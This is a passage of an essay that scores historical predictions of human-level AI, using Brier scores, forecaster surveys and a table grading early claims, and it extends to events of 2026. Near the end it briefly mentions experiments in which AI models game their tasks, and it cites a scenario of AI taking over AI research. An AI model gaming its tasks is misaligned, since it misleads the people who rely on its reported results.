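The test of success also has to be precise. Armstrong and Sotala thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was clear enough to use unchanged. But Turing described five minutes of questioning, and a program might pass that and fail in a longer conversation. When Kurzweil bet on his prediction against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor in 2002, they wrote detailed rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate.

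Even when a forecast uses precise terms, hindsight makes past events look more predictable than they were. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) advise scorers to ask how useful a forecast would have been to someone who knew only what people knew then. They also suggest imagining that someone else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, so that the forecaster's reputation doesn't affect the score.

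Many forecasts state a degree of confidence. The usual way to score those is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century scores 0.36, while a sceptic who had said 10 per cent would score 0.01. One forecast isn't enough to tell bad judgement from bad luck, so the score is most useful for people who made many.

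### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years. The forecasts were more alike in how far ahead they looked, with 34 of the 95 placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That range was also common among the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed.

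One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound important, but nobody can check it until late in the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

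Good's forecasts fit the twenty-year pattern. Muehlhauser quotes Good's 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Good later gave dates of 1978 and about 1994, which were 16 and 24 years away when he gave them. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved about fifteen years later, from 1979 to about 1994.

The habit of saying "twenty years" is a good reason to distrust the number, but not a reason to think that artificial general intelligence will never come. If it does arrive, everyone who said "twenty years" two decades earlier will have been right, including those who had no evidence. Forecasters still use the figure. In October 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin subtitled *The Singularity has been postponed* "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

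The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, and that came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Good and Moravec each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by the kind of work they did:

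| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ a good deal, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People trying to build AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

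The forecasts are also not fully independent. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70 per cent of them come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If the members of a group took their dates from one another, twenty of their forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

### How the professionals did

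Professional futurists left longer lists of predictions, which are easier to score. In 1967 Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate every item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 per cent passed. The experts gave good ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and poor ones to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

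Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. If they gave every item a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their Brier score is

$$0.45\times(0.9-1)^2+0.55\times(0.9-0)^2=0.45,$$

which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50 per cent" a hundred times. They may have meant only that most of the items had a good chance. But even at 65 per cent each, they score about 0.29.

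They were therefore overconfident, but it is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a poor result. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items. Without their judgments, a scorer can't tell which of the correct forecasts were bold and which were obvious.

Ratings of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on who does the rating. For the 2014 paper, nine volunteers judged the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, split into 172 statements. They allowed him two extra years and rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

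The software engineer Dan Luu was much stricter in 2022. An admirer had repeated the claim that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions, or 86 per cent, were accurate, and cited a list of them on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and found 7 per cent accurate. The volunteers assessed a different list, so their result and Luu's don't contradict each other, but the wide gap is a good reason to agree on the scoring rules first.

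Luu set out to compare forecasting methods, and took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he couldn't pick favourites. All of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. In Luu's view, Alvin Toffler tended to identify trends as important just before they stopped.

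Luu thinks these futurists failed because they explained everything with one or two big ideas, knew their subjects shallowly and rarely reviewed their mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the increase at the time at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

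The forecasters who did better in Luu's study, among them the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their fields thoroughly. This comparison is weaker, because Luu chose these forecasters from memory. Counting hits can also mislead, since the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score mainly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones.

Turing and Good knew computing as well as anyone of their time, but their dates were still wrong. Armstrong and Sotala plausibly attribute such errors to slow feedback, since experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right. A doctor may learn within days whether a diagnosis was correct, but Good had to wait until 1978 to check his forecast.

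### The recent mistakes went the other way

Since 2024, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI researchers were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

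The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

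Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI scored 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, on their forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

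Forecasts can also be too bold. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They could calculate this because the scenario was full of numbers, whereas Good's papers contain too few for a similar comparison.

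Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes how much the test scores mean. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff, it argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the gap is growing. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI were right, but those who predicted that it would transform the world are still waiting. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on employment or economic growth so far, which most forecasters expected.

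The early writers hardly ever allowed for the delay between building a capable machine and putting it to work. Good went from clever machines to the end of work in a single sentence. A machine can pass a test the day its makers finish it, but an employer has to find a use for it, trust it and reorganise the office around it.

### Eleven early claims

The table summarizes each claim and gives a verdict as of late 2026. A claim that includes a date counts as wrong if the predicted event did not happen by that date, even if it happened later.

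| Author and year | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer will fool the average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation | Wrong: it happened about 25 years late |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an explosion of science in 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | People will be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if, and only if, nearly perfect machine translation is possible | Right |
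| Good, 1962 | If machines hit a ceiling, they will still look things up, translate, and write mostly uninspired music and poetry at great speed | Partly right |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not before 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers will match the human brain by 2028 | Not yet testable |
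| Moravec, 1990s | Four generations of general-purpose robots, from reptile to human level, will appear between 2000 and 2040 | Wrong so far: the third is due, and the first is barely on sale |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet testable |
| Vinge, 1993 | As it approaches, machines will take over higher and higher-level jobs, and mass unemployment will finally come | Partly right |
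| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence has a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years | Not yet testable: the 40 years end in 2037 |

All five wrong claims are about dates, and no claim with a date has come out right. Choosing other claims would change the tally, but it would be hard to find an early forecast of a thinking machine that came true by its predicted date.

The writers predicted computing power much better than what computers would do with it. Turing thought the machine that passed his test would need about a billion binary digits of storage. Ordinary home computers had that much by 2000, but none of them could hold a conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants talked to a person and a program for five minutes each. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a character.

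According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict that machines would match it in 2028. A graphics card with that speed sold for about $700 by 2017, eleven years early. But the card did not have humanlike abilities. Today's leading systems run on many such chips, and training them took vastly more computing power.

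Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that takes insight. People can predict grind fairly well, and the falling price of computing is the classic example. But nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea, such as one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Moravec used his line, a forecast of grind, to predict machine intelligence, which also needed insights about how to train a network.

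Even forecasts of steady hardware progress could be too optimistic. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) notes that Good thought a billion pulses a second might be common in large computers by 1980. The Cray-1, a famous supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and chips did not reach a billion until 2000.

Good's fallback of uninspired poetry was only partly right. He meant it to describe what people would be left with if machines could go no further. It fits the chatbots of about 2023 very well, but the same kind of machine went on to prove theorems, so if there is a ceiling, it is much higher than that. It is also unclear whether the poems are still uninspired. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers preferred AI's poems to those of famous poets, though these readers were not experts and Good had specified "gifted human standards".

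I. J. Good's claim about translation and programming held up best. He thought that translating well would require a deep analysis of meaning, and that a computer would need the same ability to follow instructions in everyday language. Machine translation became very good in the late 2010s, and within a few years people were writing software by describing it in English. The transformer, which Google researchers designed for translation, made both possible. Good was only half right about the method, because he expected someone to analyse meaning, whereas engineers trained networks on huge amounts of text.

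Vinge's forecast about jobs was right about the kind of tasks AI would take over. AI now does work that people with advanced degrees used to do, but mass unemployment has not followed.

Bostrom's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2037, because he defined superintelligence as drastically outperforming the best humans "in every way", including wisdom and social skills. A machine might be able to replace every scientist and still not meet that definition because its social skills fell short.

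### How scorers fool themselves

Moravec's two claims from 1988 look right or wrong depending on which one a source cites. Infobae credits him with having foreseen the present state of AI exactly, and mentions 2028 but not 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes his 2010 date and calls it a failure. Both dates can fit the same trend in computing speed, because an expensive supercomputer reaches any given speed years before a cheap machine does. When *New York* magazine's reporter asked Moravec in 2026 whether his forecast still held, he said things were more or less on track.

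*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August, one of the five it could settle had come true. The loudest predictions are probably the most extreme ones, so this score is a poor guide to how well AI researchers forecast in general. Judging the early writers only by their most famous sentences would be the same mistake. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), jefftk remarks that he had only ever seen people cite Good's 1965 paper for a single paragraph.

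Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". No outcome could contradict that, because "may" allows for the possibility that they won't. Albright's judges disagreed most about loosely worded forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

The word "singularity" now has several meanings, which also makes forecasts about it hard to score. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus goes through several of them, including technological growth beyond human control, people merging with machines, and a future that nobody can foresee, and concludes that none has arrived. But the executives he was answering had not said which meaning they intended. Anyone scoring Vinge's forecast can avoid this problem by using his own definition, the creation of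 greater-than-human intelligence.

A forecast with no date can't be proved wrong. Butler wrote in 1863 that the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time", so no delay can disprove it. Turing's estimate that the machines would come within a thousand years, if they came at all, is nearly as hard to disprove. Armstrong and Sotala suggest extracting a smaller, testable claim from such forecasts. Butler's remark that more and more people were tending and improving machines was testable, and it proved right over the next century and a half.

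The hardest mistake to avoid is judging forecasts while AI is still changing. In a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that optimism about AI would fade and that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language. For decades he looked right. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues found his paper astonishingly prescient, though they thought he had pushed some conclusions too far. In 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in ordinary, ambiguous language. His claim that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent digital machines now looks wrong, but his explanation of why the programs of 1965 would disappoint people still stands.

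A 2014 review examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. The review said that nobody had completed these tasks "even today". Machines now use language fluently and solve problems that defeated human experts. One summer was still far too short, but until recently it was hard to tell whether the organisers' goals were premature or impossible.

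People are now making such judgements about Good and Vinge. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a dispute over whether the explosion has begun. METR, after studying private data from Anthropic, guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80 per cent of it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further unit of progress takes more resources than the last, which makes a runaway less likely. Both could be right. Until somebody can measure whether AI's contribution is growing faster than the resources needed, the verdict should be "not yet testable", with a date for looking again.

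### Whether wrong dates count against the rest

A wrong forecast date is a reason to doubt an author's other claims only to the extent that they depend on the same beliefs. Good based both his forecast date and his prediction of an intelligence explosion partly on the belief that building intelligent machines would be fairly easy once people started.

Suppose a reader in 1965 thinks designing intelligent machines is equally likely to be easy or hard, and gives an ultraintelligent machine a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2000 if it is easy and 5 per cent if it is hard. When 2000 passes without one, the chance that the work is easy falls from 50 per cent to 24. If the reader thinks such a machine would have a 70 per cent chance of causing an intelligence explosion in the easy case and 50 per cent in the hard one, the chance of an explosion, given the machine, falls from 60 per cent to about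 55. If those estimates are 90 and 30 per cent instead, it falls from 60 to about 44. The missed date is weak evidence against an explosion under the first pair of estimates and moderate evidence under the second, but it does not rule one out under either.

Wrong dates do more to weaken a forecaster's claims about what would happen if AGI were built when those claims rest on the forecaster's authority alone. Good gave an argument for an intelligence explosion that readers can check for themselves, so his wrong dates matter less than they would if he had only announced that one was coming. Wiener gave no date for his warning about machines with the wrong purpose, and experiments in which AI models game their tasks now support part of it.

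Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, in which one thing goes along with another, from a causal one, in which the first brings about the second. Good's claim linking translation to programming in English was right as a conditional, but translation didn't cause people to program in English, since both came from the same kind of network. The distinction matters for policy, because a government deciding whether to ban ultraintelligent machines needs to know whether they would cause the intelligence explosion. If the cause were instead enormous spending on computers, which might also produce the machines, a ban that left the spending alone might not prevent the explosion.

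Vinge made his forecast easier to test by describing what people should see if he was wrong. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, he wrote, growth in computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Individual processors did stop getting much faster around 2005, but mainly because they were overheating. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, total performance kept rising, and engineers now use AI to help design the chips.
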